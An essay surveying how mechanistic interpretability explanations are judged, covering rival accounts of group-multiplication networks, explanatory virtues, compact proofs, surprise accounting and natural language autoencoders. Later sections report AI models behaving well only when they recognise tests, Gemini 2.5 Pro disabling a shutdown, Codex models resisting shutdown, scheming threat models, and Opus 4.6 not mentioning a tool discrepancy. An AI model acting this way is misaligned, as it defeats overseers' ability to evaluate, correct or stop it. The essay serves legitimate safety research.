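Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that the network multiplies matrices, which are tables of numbers. A shuffle of five cards can be written as a five-by-five table, with a 1 where each card's old position meets its new one and 0s elsewhere. Multiplying two such tables gives the table for the combined shuffle. On this account, the network looks up a compressed version of the table for each shuffle, and its neurons multiply the two. To score a possible answer, it multiplies the result by the table that undoes that answer and adds up the numbers on the diagonal. With full-size tables, this sum is the number of cards that end up where they started. It is 5 for the right answer and at most 3 for any other, because one card cannot be the only one out of place.

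This procedure's predicted scores accounted for 84.8% of the variance in the network's logits. When Chughtai and colleagues replaced the logits with the predicted scores, the loss fell by 70%. The circles in the network that adds modulo 113 are a special case, in which the matrices contain the cosines and sines of angles.

Stander, Yu and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) and, apart from one simple case, found no sign that the neurons multiply matrices. They found that almost every neuron responds the same way to all shuffles in the same class, called a coset. One coset contains all the shuffles that move the top card to the bottom.

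A neuron can check whether the combined shuffle belongs to this class without working out the rest of the shuffle. The first shuffle moves the top card to some position, and the second moves the card in some position to the bottom. If these positions match, the top card ends up at the bottom. The neuron assigns the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 to the five positions for the first shuffle, and the same values with opposite signs for the second, so the two values cancel exactly when the positions match. If their sum is positive, the neuron activates, and the network can rule out every answer that moves the top card to the bottom. Other neurons cover the negative sums and the other 24 pairs of old and new positions.

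The two accounts select different facts about the network but predict nearly the same outputs. If the network rules out wrong moves one by one, an answer's score depends on how many cards it puts in the same place as the right answer, and the sum along the diagonal in the other account counts those same cards. Stander and colleagues therefore tested the internal steps. They flipped the signs of the values for one of the two shuffles, so that matching positions no longer cancelled, and accuracy fell from over 99.9% to zero. Flipping both sets of signs changed nothing. They also made the neurons respond to negative sums as well as positive ones. This should help a network that relies on cancellation, and the loss did fall.

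These results are weaker evidence for cosets than they look. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) ran the same interventions on a network to which the coset account could not apply, and the results pointed in the same direction. They also found gaps in both accounts. Chughtai and colleagues had treated the way the neurons multiply matrices as a black box, and Stander and colleagues had not explained why the network's particular values work. For example, the values 4, 0.02, 0.01, 0 and −0.01 would also cancel whenever the positions match, but a network that used them would barely distinguish most mismatches from a match.

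Wu and colleagues found a structure that fits both observations. For four cards, it is a tetrahedron with one card at each corner. Every shuffle corresponds to a rotation or reflection that rearranges the corners. The matrices describe these movements, and a coset contains all the movements that take a given corner to the same place. For five cards, the shape has five corners and needs four dimensions, and the network needs a neuron for each of the 5 × 5 = 25 ordered pairs of corners. The neuron count also explains why networks in the first study learned one kind of matrix much more often than another of the same size. The smallest shape for the second kind has ten corners, so it needs 100 neurons instead of 25.

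Wu and colleagues compared the explanations by turning each into a proof that a network answers at least a certain share of the 14,400 questions correctly. They applied the proofs to 100 networks they had trained. The proof based on cosets guaranteed 0% for every network. The proof based on the new account guaranteed at least 95% for 45 of the networks, and took about a third as long as checking every question. For about half the networks, it guaranteed nothing. The researchers examined these more closely and found that many lacked the structure the explanation describes.

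Neither original group's explanation came out best. Each group had reported a real property of individual neurons, and all 100 networks had both properties, but neither property explains how the neurons work together. The proofs are less conclusive than the figure of 0% suggests, because Wu and colleagues had to write the proof for the coset account themselves and admit that some of its worst-case assumptions may have been too strong. Their own account is better than its rivals where it applies, but it covers only about half of the networks.

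### Explanatory virtues

Ayonrinde and Jaburi use this dispute to argue that researchers need shared criteria for choosing between explanations. They take their criteria from four traditions in the philosophy of science. They call these criteria explanatory virtues because they think an explanation that has them is more likely to be true.

The accuracy of an explanation *E* is P(*x* | *E*), the probability it gives to the observed data *x*. An explanation that gives each of ten independent observations a probability of 0.9 has an accuracy of 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. Fruitfulness has the same formula but uses data that were not available when the explanation was devised.

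Co-explanation compares the probability of all the observations together with the product of their separate probabilities:

log [P(*x*₁, *x*₂, … | *E*) / (P(*x*₁ | *E*) × P(*x*₂ | *E*) × …)]

Suppose two lamps are both on, and one explanation is that they share a switch that is on half the time. Each lamp then has a probability of ½ of being on, and so does the pair. Dividing the pair's probability by the product of the lamps' separate probabilities gives ½ ÷ ¼ = 2, and the score is the base-2 logarithm of this ratio, or one bit. If each lamp had its own switch, the ratio would be 1 and the score zero. Both explanations account equally well for each lamp, but only the shared switch connects them. The explanation of shuffling in terms of corners has a similar advantage, since one structure accounts for the matrices, the cosets and the number of neurons.

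Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish three measures of simplicity. Parsimony counts the things an explanation mentions, conciseness is the explanation's length in bits, and complexity is the length of the shortest program that could generate it. The first million digits of π take many bits to write out, but a short program can generate them, so they score poorly on conciseness and well on complexity.

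The choice of measure affects which features researchers find. Sparse autoencoders trained to use few features at once tend to merge "blue" and "square" into "blue square". With three colours and three shapes, this saves no bits, because picking one of nine combinations takes about 3.2 bits, the same as picking a colour and a shape separately. But merging makes the list of features longer, and with 100 colours and 100 shapes it would need 10,000 entries instead of 200. The list of separate colours and shapes is therefore simpler when measured in bits. Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that replacing parsimony with conciseness stops sparse autoencoders from splitting features unnecessarily and gives researchers a principled way to choose the length of the list.

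They take another virtue from the physicist David Deutsch, who thinks good explanations are hard to vary. The Greek myth of Persephone explains winter by a goddess's yearly stay in the underworld, but the story would work just as well with a different god and a different journey. The tilt of the Earth's axis is much harder to replace. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define a score

*hv*(*E*) = log P(*x* | *E*) − *k*(*E*)

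where *k* is a measure of complexity, and call an explanation hard to vary if it is at a local maximum of this score. In other words, no small edit improves it. Adding a special case to save a theory raises the first term but also the second, so it helps only if the gain in accuracy is worth the extra complexity. A network's computational trace is easy to vary because one can round many of its numbers, which makes it shorter, without losing much accuracy.

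Two rival explanations can both be hard to vary, because an explanation can be at a local maximum without having the highest score. Ranking them requires comparing their scores, which requires agreeing on *k*. A simple explanation of a network is also not obviously more likely to be true, since training isn't guaranteed to produce a simple procedure.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi think sparse autoencoders do fairly well on testable predictions and on co-explanation, because the same list of features must account for every activation in a layer. But the explanations can be easy to vary. Some features barely affect what the network does, so they are close to free parameters, and researchers often make the list longer without a clear reason. Circuit analysis does better on causes and on matching the network under interventions. It is weak on unification because researchers usually study one circuit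 at a time and give no credit to explanations that show how two tasks share components. It also has few general laws about which circuits to expect.

They rate compact proofs, the method Wu and colleagues used, as the most promising of the methods they consider. Jaburi helped develop that method, so this is not a neutral verdict. The comparison is also uneven, because compact proofs only evaluate explanations that researchers have found by other means.

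### Counting the bits

If we measure complexity in bits and take the logarithm in base 2, −*hv*(*E*) is the description length of the data, which is the number of bits needed to state the explanation plus the number needed to correct its mistakes. We can calculate this by hand for addition modulo 113.

There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs of numbers to add. Each answer has 113 possible values and so takes log₂ 113, or about 6.8 bits, to record. A table of all the answers therefore takes about 87,000 bits. Suppose a trained network gets 128 of the answers wrong. The rule "add the numbers and take the remainder after dividing by 113" then describes the network correctly on the other 12,641 pairs. In a compact notation, the rule fits into 200 bits, the length of 25 characters of ordinary text. Each exception takes about 13.6 bits to identify the pair and 6.8 bits to give the network's answer,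 or about 20.5 bits in total.

Suppose someone finds a pattern in the mistakes, perhaps that most occur when both numbers are large, and stating it takes another 300 bits. Whether the pattern is worth stating depends on how many exceptions it removes.

| Explanation | Bits for the rule | Exceptions | Bits for the exceptions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table of every answer | – | – | – | 87,000 |
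| Short rule | 200 | 128 | 2,600 | 2,800 |
| Refinement that removes half the exceptions | 500 | 64 | 1,300 | 1,800 |
| Refinement that removes ten exceptions | 500 | 118 | 2,400 | 2,900 |

The refinement shortens the total description if it removes at least 15 exceptions. Leverage, the political scientists' ratio of effects explained to causes used, has no such threshold, because nobody knows how to count causes. Bits are easier to count, but the result still depends on the notation. For example, the order of the exceptions doesn't matter, and a list that didn't encode it would reduce the total for the short rule to about 2,100 bits. Each exception would then take fewer bits, so the refinement would have to remove about 23 of them.

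These totals cover only the network's outputs, so an account of the circles would score worse than the rule for addition. The account would get credit for describing the circles only if the data to be described included the network's activations.

### Proofs as a test of understanding

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test of how well someone understands a network. Anyone can prove how accurate a small network is by trying every input, but someone who understands the network should be able to prove nearly the same result with much less work. Passing the test usually requires some knowledge of the network's internal steps.

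The 151 networks in the study read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. They were right 99.92% of the time on average. Each has a single attention head, which gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one and then copies the number it attends to most.

One proof checks all of the roughly 17 million possible inputs, which takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations. A second proof takes about 34 million operations and guarantees an accuracy of 95.3%. It uses how the network's parts fit together to show that, if the network is right about certain inputs with at most three different numbers, it must also be right about inputs that mix them. A third kind of proof also uses the finding that small numbers get very little attention. It assumes that the most damaging small number is present, rather than checking each one separately. The best proof of this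 kind takes about two million operations but guarantees an accuracy of only 70.2%.

Shorter proofs required more understanding of the network but gave weaker guarantees, partly because researchers' understanding was incomplete. A proof also has to assume that the parts they cannot explain take the worst possible values, which is harsher than an ordinary ablation. Even when proofs were equally long, the guarantees were stronger for networks that fit the simplified description more closely. Comparing proofs by length and strength of guarantee therefore seems to measure how good an explanation is, at least in these networks.

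A guarantee based on the worst case soon becomes too pessimistic. Gross and colleagues tried simplifying several matrices in the attention head separately. Each simplification caused only a small error, but the worst possible combination of these errors was orders of magnitude larger than the actual combined error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why errors don't build up across a network. If so, a network could be easy to understand in outline and still have no compact proof.

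A proof's length is also a poor guide to how easily people can follow it. A computer can run two million operations quickly, but nobody would read them. These proofs concern how often a network gives the right answer, so understanding why it succeeds improves them more than understanding why it makes a particular mistake.

### Surprise accounting

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) funded the work by Gross and colleagues but concluded that proof is too strict a standard for large networks. Mathematicians can't prove that about a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, but they expect it because the digits look random and nobody has found a reason for one digit to be more common than another. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* proposes similar reasoning for networks. A heuristic explanation assumes that the parts of a network are unrelated until researchers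 find a connection and revise the explanation. For the networks that pick the largest of four numbers, ARC's estimates of accuracy came much closer to the truth than the proofs did, although such estimates, unlike proofs, can be wrong.

ARC scores these explanations by surprise accounting, which adds the surprise in the explanation itself (how many things in it just happened to be true) to the surprise that remains once one has the explanation. Both are measured in bits, and a lower total is better.

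ARC's example is a small electronic circuit that combines eight true-or-false inputs through AND, OR and NOT gates. It outputs "true" for all 2⁸ = 256 combinations of those inputs. With no explanation, each output is as surprising as a fair coin landing heads, which is one bit, so the total surprise is 256 bits.

The last gate is an OR gate, which outputs "true" three quarters of the time if its inputs are random. Specifying this takes one bit, because it could have been an AND gate. The remaining surprise is 256 × log₂(1/0.75), or about 106 bits, and the total falls to 107.25. Describing a pattern in the NOT gates of the circuit's two halves takes another 15 bits and raises the probability of "true" only to 0.78, so the total falls only slightly, to 107.17. The AND and OR gates also follow a pattern. Wherever the top half has one type, the bottom half has the other. Describing this takes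 seven more bits and completes the explanation, because the two patterns together make the bottom half the exact opposite of the top half. One of two opposites is always true, so the final OR gate always outputs "true". No surprise remains, and the total is 23 bits.

The final explanation depended on the pattern in the NOT gates, but that pattern alone reduced the total by less than a tenth of a bit. If the pattern had taken one more bit to describe, someone who accepted only immediate improvements would have rejected it and stopped at 107 bits. An explanation can therefore be hard to vary, in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's sense, and still be far from the best one.

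Surprise accounting differs from counting the bits needed to describe outputs. The shortest description of this circuit's outputs is "always true", which takes almost no bits but does not explain why the circuit behaves that way. ARC takes the circuit as given and asks why its outputs are always true. The bit counts depend on an assumption about what else the circuit could have been. There are 16 possible two-input gates, and if all of them had been equally likely, noticing the OR gate would have taken four bits instead of one.

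In principle, surprise accounting also shows when to stop looking for a better explanation. ARC's *AlgZoo* counts a network as fully understood when the total surprise is no greater than the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting the network. The smallest network it analyses in detail has ten weights and picks the smaller of two numbers, with about one mistake in 13,000. The explanation has a total surprise of 40 bits: 14 from checking the signs and sizes of the weights, four from checking which of two quantities is larger in four kinds of case, and 22 from checking that two quantities are almost equal in two other kinds. ARC says only that this total plausibly matches the amount of optimisation, so the stopping point is approximate even for a network this small.

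In the network with 432 weights, trained to find the second-largest of ten numbers, ARC identified what five of the 16 neurons do. One tracks the largest number before the most recent one. ARC used this idea to build a larger network by hand that is right 99% of the time, compared with 95.3% for the trained one. But most of the other 11 neurons have many strong connections and remain unexplained. ARC could not use what it knew to estimate the trained network's accuracy well, so by this standard a convincing description of several neurons can still fall far short of an explanation.

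### More than one perfect explanation

Even with strict criteria, there may be no single best explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using a network with two layers of three neurons, small enough to check every possible circuit. The network had learned XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

One can compute XOR by checking that at least one input is true and that not both are. One can also check whether the first is true without the second, or the second without the first. Both procedures give the same outputs but use different intermediate steps, so it makes sense to ask which one a given network uses.

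Méloux and colleagues looked for explanations of a network in both of the usual ways. When they looked for circuits first, they found many that computed XOR perfectly, each with several valid interpretations. When they started with two candidate procedures, they found both in the network, each in several places, and each passed every test of its internal steps perfectly. They had fixed in advance what was to be explained and the rules for simplifying it, so the explanations were all answers to the same question.

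Some of these duplicates may be less troubling than they look, because if two circuits are backups for each other, a completeness test would reject both in favour of a larger circuit that contains them. But this test would not help choose between two interpretations of the same circuit. XOR also has only four possible inputs, so there are few cases in which rival explanations could differ. A harder task would provide more cases but would also need a larger network, with far more places to find a match by accident.

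The search for a given procedure inside a network relies on the theory of causal abstraction. A procedure is a causal abstraction of a network if researchers can match the procedure's variables to parts of the network so that changing a variable and changing the matching part have corresponding effects. The benchmark test for the carried 1 in addition applies this idea. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) presents the theory as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability, intended partly to keep researchers from giving explanations that have nothing to do with a network's internals.

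Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that the theory cannot do this without further assumptions. If researchers may use any mapping between a network's activations and a procedure's variables, then under reasonable conditions every network matches every procedure. This is because a powerful enough mapping can perform the procedure's computation itself. Suppose a network only stores the numbers 17 and 25. A mapping that can add will produce a carried 1 from the activations, even though the network never computes one.

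Most researchers avoid this by allowing only linear mappings. That is reasonable if networks store features linearly, but whether they do is something the explanation was supposed to help discover. If researchers allow more complicated mappings, Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity a better match justifies.

One possible answer, based on description length, is to count the bits in the mapping as part of the explanation. If the mapping itself performs addition, the instructions for addition would then make the explanation longer. Absurd matches would therefore rank poorly, but the ranking of explanations with similar lengths would still depend on the notation, as it did for addition modulo 113.

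### Replies to the problem

One reply is that explanations don't have to be unique. Méloux and colleagues point out that researchers could accept any explanation that lets them predict or control the network. This is sensible if the goal is to correct a particular error, and two explanations that succeed equally well are then equally good. But it leaves open which procedure the network uses, which is what Chughtai's and Stander's groups disagreed about. Méloux and colleagues also suggest stricter criteria, or requiring an explanation to pass several kinds of test.

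Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, follow the stricter route. Like the calculation for addition, their formula adds the length of the explanation to the length of the corrections it needs. But they set a minimum standard of faithfulness and then look for the least complex explanation that meets it, rather than simply minimising the total. This makes sense because researchers have the whole network and don't have to guess at it from noisy data.

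They also apply the standard to each component. An explanation is compositionally faithful if someone could use it to reconstruct what every component does, to within a chosen margin of error. Calling a component "a mathematical function" is true but too vague to show what it does. The rule "add and take the remainder" would also fail if the components were the layers of the trained network, because nobody could reconstruct the circles from it.

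However, Gauderis and colleagues also let researchers reorganise a network into simpler components if its outputs stay the same. This is reasonable because a single step in the computation may be spread over several layers. But a reorganisation that preserves only outputs could in principle replace the circles with ordinary addition, and the explanation would then be faithful only to the new components. The margin of error causes another difficulty. Exact descriptions of every component combine into an exact account of the whole network, but small errors in those descriptions may build up, as they did in the proofs by Gross and colleagues.

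Sun and Toneva test whether two networks share an interpretation without trying to say what it is. They make variants of each network by altering components that seem to play no part in the task, which should leave the interpretation unchanged. Then they check whether a network's activations resemble those of its own variants more than those of the other network. The score is close to 1 if the activations are equally similar to both, and close to 0 if its own variants are always more similar.

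The researchers tested the method on networks that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six procedures for this task, four that sort the list and two that count, and made 100 networks for each. Pairs of networks that used the same procedure scored high. Pairs that sorted in different ways averaged 0.43, and pairs in which one network sorted and the other counted scored only 0.01. The method therefore detects degrees of similarity as well as exact matches, although in this test the researchers had built every network and knew which procedure each one used.

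They also tried it on language models that choose between "Mary" and "John". Earlier studies had found that GPT-2 models use one circuit for this and Pythia models use a different one. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. Pythia models with 160 million and 2.8 billion weights appeared to share an interpretation, so researchers could study the small one and apply what they learn to the large one.

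This comparison can show which networks an explanation applies to, but not which of two explanations of the same network is better. Wu and colleagues found that their explanation fitted only about half of their networks, and the comparison might have sorted the networks before anyone had explained them. Researchers still have to identify the components that don't matter. The method also measures similarity with linear mappings, so two networks that follow the same procedure could look different if they store some features nonlinearly.

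## Should the reader's purpose decide what a report includes?

An explanation can be better than all its rivals and still leave out too much to be useful. How much it can leave out may depend on what the reader wants to do with it. A mechanic who has to stop a car from stalling needs to know less about the engine than an inspector who has to certify that it will never catch fire.

### How much must one explain to rule something out?

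Greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues (2023) discussed this question in an online debate, *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris were sceptical of the field, and Neel Nanda defended it. They scored an explanation by how much of a network's performance remains when the explanation's predictions replace the output of the part being explained, with mean ablation counting as 0%.

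Nanda's best example was an attention head in GPT-2 Small that stops the network from repeating a word when repetition would be a mistake. Describing the head this way recovered 77% of what it contributes, and a more specific description recovered 30 to 40%. Nanda found this encouraging, but the sceptics replied that safety might require "many nines of reliability".

Greenblatt suggested a threshold of about 99% for large models. Suppose a program that predicts words only from how common they are has a loss of 7, a weak language model has a loss of 2.1 and a strong one has a loss of 2.0. The weak model achieves 4.9 / 5.0, or 98%, of the strong model's improvement over the program. Greenblatt thought the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 was roughly this size, though he had not double-checked the figure. An explanation of 90% of GPT-4's performance might therefore cover only abilities that much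 weaker models already had and that nobody was worried about.

Nanda called the point compelling, but replied that GPT-4 was probably not 1% better everywhere. Most of the difference that matters for safety might come from a few places where GPT-4 is right and GPT-3.5 is wrong, and researchers could study those. This is a good reply, but it counts against using any percentage of average performance as the threshold, since an explanation could score 99.5% and still miss those few places.

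The sceptics were most concerned about scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims while appearing to cooperate. Whatever an explanation leaves out could contain the scheming. One sceptic added that even a complete translation of the network into a huge readable program might not help, because its parts could interact in ways nobody foresaw. This sceptic doubted that such evidence would ever make scheming seem more than ten times less likely. A tenfold reduction in the odds would be a large change but not proof. Someone who started with odds of 1 to 4 (a 20% chance) would end with odds of 1 to 40 (about 2.4%).

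How complete an explanation must be depends on whether the reader wants to show that something is present or absent. Showing that a model schemes could be much easier than showing that it doesn't, since a single input that makes the model try to seize power would be enough. An explanation that covers only part of the model can't rule out scheming in the rest.

In a comment on the debate, John Wentworth suggested the intermediate goal of finding a small set of variables that determines some outcome almost exactly, which would rule out everything else as a direct influence on it. If a dozen activations determined whether a model refuses a request, one could ignore the rest of the network when predicting refusals. Rohin Shah answered that people who look for circuits already try to do this, and that the hard part is reaching 99% while leaving out most of the network.

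### Google DeepMind changes course

Two years later, Nanda's team gave up the goal of completely reverse-engineering networks. In Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), the team wrote that such ambitious work, including its own, had made disappointing progress. Sparse autoencoders still left large errors, and backup components made ablations hard to interpret. Most existing techniques also struggled with the behaviour that now mattered most, such as large models reasoning at length and using tools. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda in July 2025, summed up the change as a move from a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal".

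The team now recommends starting from a goal that matters for the safety of future AI and choosing a proxy task, a test on today's models that tracks progress towards that goal. Researchers should try the simplest methods first and use complicated ones only if those fail. An explanation should then include whatever helps with the task.

Google DeepMind's main example is Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's tests for misaligned behaviour found none, but the model had become good at recognising tests and behaved well when it did. Anthropic researchers used two contrasting prompts to calculate a direction in the activations that represented being tested, then subtracted it. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to about 8%. The researchers understood little of what was happening inside the model, and sparse autoencoders did no better than this one direction. Google DeepMind says the method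 may be flawed because the direction might itself contain something related to misbehaviour, but considers this unlikely here.

The team's experience with sparse autoencoders was another reason for the change. The team spent much of 2024 working on them and judged them by how closely they reconstructed activations with a given number of features. The reconstructions improved, but nobody could say what a smaller error was useful for. Tests on tasks were more informative. The researchers had expected a classifier built from a few readable features to handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary probe, but it mostly didn't. Sparse autoencoders were useful for finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as features that indicate whether a model knows facts about a given person, but simpler methods usually worked better when researchers already knew what to look for.

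In another case, the researchers explained a model's behaviour without using its internals. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems on a computer that would shut down when the model asked for the next problem, and the model sometimes disabled the shutdown. The reasoning it wrote out before acting suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When the researchers told it that the shutdown did, it always complied. By Woodward's test this is a good explanation, because changing the instruction changed the outcome. It may not apply to other models, since the research group Palisade later found that some Codex models still occasionally resisted shutdown after the same clarification.

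These cases show that one can fix or diagnose a particular behaviour without understanding most of the network, but not that a fuller understanding is unachievable. Cammarata argued ten months later that most neurons are readable. If that is right, the ambitious approach is more promising than it seemed in 2025.

### What a task can miss

The blog post *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (May 2026) argues that this approach combines the disadvantages of science and engineering. It describes two ways to judge research, by whether it helps people understand a model and by whether it improves some measure of the model's behaviour. Working with a model's internals takes extra effort, but researchers who do it have to compete with people who just change the prompt. The projects that survive are then those that improved the measure, whether or not anyone learned something from them.

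Google DeepMind had already partly answered this. A proxy task can test understanding, for example by having researchers discover a goal that others have hidden in a model, or predict what a small change to a prompt will do. A project that aims to understand something also doesn't always have to beat simpler methods. But the team advises researchers to explore for about two weeks, then look for a task that confirms their insight, and to extend the deadline only once. Researchers who followed this advice would probably drop an insight that still had no obvious test after a month.

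According to the same essay, the Sonnet 4.5 case began with curiosity rather than a task, when someone at Anthropic wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. Jack Lindsey, who leads that team, finds objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end but not very helpful along the way. A reader of the essay made a similar objection, asking how Newton or Darwin could have predicted the uses of their theories before developing them. The team agrees that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thinks too many already do.

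A task can also stop measuring what it was meant to measure. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that only catches a model writing "I should lie now". It would do very well on a benchmark full of such statements but miss a model that lies without writing them. The essay recommends regularly looking for ways a method could succeed at the task without meeting the goal. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a mostly favourable review, objects that the essay never explains how a researcher would notice when this has already happened.

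In the 2023 debate, Lucius Bushnaq gave an imaginary example of what a researcher might miss. A network draws whatever animal the user asks for. Its first half turns the request into fifty numbers for things like size, furriness and tail length, and its second half draws a shape from these numbers. A sparse autoencoder trained on the second half might well find features for "giraffe" and "elephant", although that half works only with the fifty numbers. Someone who only needs to detect when the network is drawing a giraffe needs no explanation beyond the "giraffe" feature. But anyone who set the fifty numbers to suit a unicorn would get a unicorn, even if the network had never seen one, and a list of familiar animals doesn't show this. The detector's makers could not learn from its success that their explanation was missing anything.

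In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), Christopher Potts of Stanford makes a more general case for theory. He compares AI researchers who think they can do without scientific theories to structural engineers who think they don't need models of wind. But he concedes that, as of August 2025, interpretability had no success story in safety. When a version of GPT-4o began to flatter its users excessively, people noticed from its behaviour and fixed it by changing its training and instructions. If his own livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, Potts would rely on large teams trying to make it misbehave, and invest in interpretability for the time when such tests stop working. His argument supports seeking understanding before anyone has a use for it, but doesn't imply that every report should include all of it.

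### Reports in plain English

In May 2026 Anthropic published *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026), which presents a method that makes the conflict between usefulness and understanding unusually clear. The method trains two modified copies of a language model. The verbalizer receives the activations from one layer at one token and describes them in a few short paragraphs of English. The reconstructor receives only this text and predicts the original activations. Training rewards the pair when the predicted activations are close to the originals.

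The score is one minus the ratio of the reconstruction's average squared error to the error from always guessing the average activation. If guessing the average gives an error of 10 and the reconstruction gives 3, the score is 0.7. The finished pairs scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

Text can get a high value on this score without being true or even readable. The reconstructor could work equally well from a private code. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both copies on another Claude model's summaries of ordinary text, then penalised the verbalizer for departing too far from that style. Paraphrasing its descriptions or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, so they don't seem to rely on hidden codes.

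The descriptions have been useful. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions showed that it was treating the user as a Russian speaker long before it answered. This led the researchers to training data in which someone had translated the questions but not the answers. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a shorter account for general readers, also reports an auditing game in which an AI agent had to discover the hidden motive of a deliberately misaligned model. Agents with no access to the training data succeeded less than 3% of the time without the descriptions and still only 12 to 15% of the time with them.

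The descriptions leave out a lot, since each covers only one token at one layer and doesn't show how the network produced its activations or how it uses them next. The choice of layer also affects what they include. In the auditing game, descriptions from a later layer often mentioned the model's odd behaviors but not the motive that connected them. Each description is also hundreds of tokens long, so researchers can't read everything. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens.

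This affected their measurements of whether Opus 4.6 suspected that it was being tested. They read descriptions at 50 random tokens of each response and counted the response if any description mentioned a test. On one set of coding problems, they found suspicion 26% of the time, compared with less than 1% in ordinary use. But on a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, they found suspicion less often than the model openly expressed it. If suspicion appears at 30 of a response's 3,000 tokens, a random sample of 50 tokens would miss it about 60% of the time.

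The descriptions also contain false statements. One attributed the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" to a text about a rabbit that contained nothing like it. False claims about the text remained about equally common throughout training, even as the reconstructions improved. General themes are more reliable than details, and so are claims that recur at several tokens, so Anthropic reads the descriptions for themes and tries to confirm them by other methods.

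Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the problem lies in the reconstruction score. A good score shows that a text contains enough information to pick out an activation, but not that the text is true. "The man in the red coat" may be enough to find someone at a party even if the coat is orange. Šekrst and Geld accept that the model's state differs between tests and ordinary use, but point out that the difference might represent artificial-sounding prompts rather than a belief about being tested.

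Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested this on one publicly released pair. The reconstructor ranked the right description above descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. But when the alternative was the same description with one claim made false, it ranked the original higher only 60.2% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and with only 35 cases and a standard error of 6.7 points, the difference could easily be chance. The test was also easier than a human reader's task, because the reconstructor could compare each text with the real activation and a reader cannot. It covered only claims about the conversation, so results might be better or worse for claims about the model's intentions, which are harder to check.

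In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained a reconstructor to predict the range of activations that fit a text instead of a single one. They found that this limited the growth of false claims without making the texts less informative. They also score information, truth and writing quality separately, so a gain in one is less likely to hide a loss in another.

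*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* uses these autoencoders as its main example and argues that they may fail on both scoreboards, because nobody can trace a claim back to part of an activation and the claim may be invented. The first half is right, but the second goes too far. As the faulty translations show, an investigator who needs ideas about where to look can tolerate many false leads if they are easy to check, though one who wants to use a description as evidence of what a model intended cannot.

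### What the listener already believes

Even readers with the same task may need different explanations, because they know different things. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017, published in a journal in 2019), the computer scientist Tim Miller reviewed research on explanation from psychology, philosophy and other fields. People ask contrastive questions, about why one thing happened rather than another. They rarely expect a complete list of causes, and select a few in ways that are often biased. Citing a cause usually works better than citing a probability. Explaining is also a social act, and speakers fit their explanations to what they think the listener believes.

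*Explainable AI* (2017), following Lipton, points out that a complete answer to a contrastive question can leave out most of the causes. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) adds that people tend to ask for explanations when something seems abnormal, so the contrast is often with what they expected.

These findings describe what people prefer, which can be a bad guide to what they need. Someone who has to decide whether to release a model may need a probability, even if a story about causes is more satisfying. The idea that explanations answer surprises also leads to odd results when it is applied strictly. *Adequate and fair explanations* (2020) says that a person needs an explanation when her beliefs did not lead her to expect the outcome. Suppose a woman expects a bank to refuse her a loan because her income is low, and it refuses because of her postcode. She isn't surprised, so on this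 view she needs no explanation, although she is wrong about the reason. The paper treats whether her reason matches the bank's as a separate question, but that question is probably more important to someone who has been refused unfairly. The paper does require a fair explanation to reveal any prejudicial factors.

Mahon, Ford and Hackett (2026), in *A Definition of Good Explanations and the Challenges Explaining LLM Outputs*, start from counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have changed the outcome. They argue that a good explanation must also take into account how strongly the listener already believes each fact it could include. Suppose a bank would have approved a loan if the applicant had earned more or had lived at her address for longer. If she knows her income but not that the bank counts a recent move against her, telling her about the move is more helpful. If the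 bank has an old address on file and wrongly thinks she moved last month, she also needs to be told about that mistake, or she will reject the explanation as absurd.

Fitting an explanation to its audience works well in a conversation, where the listener can object. The writer of a published report has to guess what thousands of readers believe. The same problem arises in Harding and colleagues' model of helpful answers when the audience is unknown. Guessing is harder when the report is about a language model, because most people have no beliefs about a direction in a network's activations. A report that mentions one first has to explain what it means.

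### One answer, three readers

One case that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues investigated shows how much the reader matters. A user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. Its instructions said that users could not see the tool's output, for security reasons, but also told it to report results accurately.

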